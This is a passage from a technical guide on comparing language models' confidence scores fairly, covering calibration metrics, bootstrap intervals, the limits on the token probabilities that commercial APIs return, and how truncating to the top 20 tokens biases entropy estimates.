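
If both models score a common set of answers to avoid this problem, the comparison tests them as judges of supplied answers and may reveal little about how well either can flag its own errors. This is because a model's token probability for an answer depends partly on whether the model would have written that answer. Kim and Kang found that, after the confidence prompt, the dataset's reference answer scored 0.458 lower on average than the model's own answer.

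### A sound comparison

A fair comparison uses the same questions and instructions for every model, each in the model's own chat template. It also needs several prompts, because a single prompt may suit one model better. On the film reviews, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that accuracy varied by 92 percentage points across four prompts for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but by only 3 points for Qwen 2.5 3B. Across ten models, size didn't reliably predict this variation.

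The developer also needs one rule for finding the answer in every model's reply, and should check it by hand on a sample from each model. Saving the full replies lets the developer rescore them if the rule turns out to favor one model. For open questions, the score should cover the whole answer, or whole words if the answer is part of a longer sentence. First-token scores are useful within one model, but they are comparable across models only if the first tokens mark the same choice, as answer letters do.

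Next, the developer sets aside some labeled questions and uses them to recalibrate each model separately. Logistic regression with the score as its only input is often enough. The developer then uses the remaining questions to check whether a recalibrated 0.8 corresponds to about 80% accuracy in both models. Keeping whichever answer has the higher score makes sense only if it does. A recalibration fitted to trivia may fail on graduate-level science, so the labeled questions should resemble the ones the system will receive.

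Calibration and ranking need separate figures, so each ECE should appear beside an AUROC, and each AUROC beside the model's accuracy.

Comparing error at equal coverage is the most direct way to answer the practical question. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers rather than withholding its answer. The developer sets each model's threshold so that both answer the same share, then compares their error rates, as in the example with V and W. A similar measure, AURC, averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is about 0.06 for V and 0.22 for W if tied scores are ordered randomly. AURC depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank its answers, which is useful for choosing a model but a drawback for studying confidence alone.

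The difference between two models also needs an interval. The developer can redraw the shared questions at random, as Gabriel and Wang did, and recompute the difference each time. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a paired interval. Because both models answer the same questions, much of the effect of an unusually hard sample cancels in the difference.

Without intervals, small differences can look like reversals. When Kim and Kang changed the scoring context, the AUROC ranking of token probability and stated confidence reversed in 13 of 20 settings, but the intervals supported only eight of these reversals. Adding questions narrows the intervals slowly. Gabriel and Wang estimate that doubling their 1,000 questions would have narrowed each AUROC interval by only about 0.007.

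If the comparison includes stated confidence, the developer should also report how often each model gives a usable number, because an average over only the usable replies would hide failures to give one. In the audit, Mistral gave a usable number for 0.2% of the film reviews with one prompt and for at least 94% with each of the other three.

### What commercial interfaces return

A developer who runs an open model can read the whole probability distribution at every position. Companies that sell access to models return much less of it, and several of their newest models return no token probabilities.

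OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* permits log probabilities only in requests with reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so their token probabilities are unavailable. Models that do return them give at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and sometimes fewer, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. Support has been uneven in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported getting up to five alternatives from GPT-5.1 but server errors from GPT-5.2 when requesting more than one.

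Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface. The layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty.

Google has moved in the same direction, although the evidence is less formal. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. The documentation for LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates per step. But J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the two newer models returned no probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them, but it is unclear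 whether its author worked for Google.

| Model and interface | Token probabilities | Alternatives per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Up to 20 |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible layer | No | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.X | No, according to a forum reply | – |

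A developer can read GPT-6 Sol's token probabilities only when it answers directly. This limits comparisons, because those probabilities are weak evidence about the answer it would give after reasoning. OpenAI's interface also returns probabilities only for tokens the model writes, so a developer can't use it to repeat Kim and Kang's experiment, in which they scored a fixed answer in several contexts.

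### What a limit of 20 tokens does to entropy

A limit of 20 alternatives doesn't affect the sequence probability, which needs only the probability of each token the model wrote. Entropy needs the whole distribution. If m is the total probability of the missing tokens, then

H = h(m) + (1 − m) × H(top) + m × H(rest)

Here H(top) and H(rest) are the entropies within the two groups after rescaling each to sum to one, and h(m) is the entropy of the split between them, −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂ (1 − m). Rescaling the top 20 and ignoring the rest gives H(top), which is too low whenever m is above zero.

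The error can be large even when little probability is missing. Suppose H(top) is 1 bit and the missing probability is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. The true entropy is 1.17 bits if 1% is missing and 1.73 bits if 5% is missing.

Sneiderman tested this on models he ran himself by discarding all but the top tokens and recomputing the results. For multiple-choice questions, the ECE was the same with five tokens as with about 99,000. But in 140 open-ended texts, about one position in five had more than 1% of the probability outside the top 20 tokens. That share may be smaller at the first token of a short factual answer than at a typical position in open-ended text, but he didn't report it separately.

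Truncation can also distort a comparison between an open model and a commercial one. Gabriel and Wang's φ uses the top 100 tokens, and a developer limited to 20 might replace log 100 with log 20 in the formula. Model X's distribution over the three cities, with an entropy of 1.49 bits, would then score 0.66 instead of 0.78, even though the cut-off removes no probability. Both models need the same cut-off, even if one could provide more tokens.

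Without token probabilities, a developer can sample answers and group them by meaning. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request. Anthropic's newer models also don't accept temperatures below 1, which rules out greedy decoding. Sampling at a temperature of 1 estimates the probability of the whole answer, which doesn't depend on how a model's vocabulary splits the answer into tokens.
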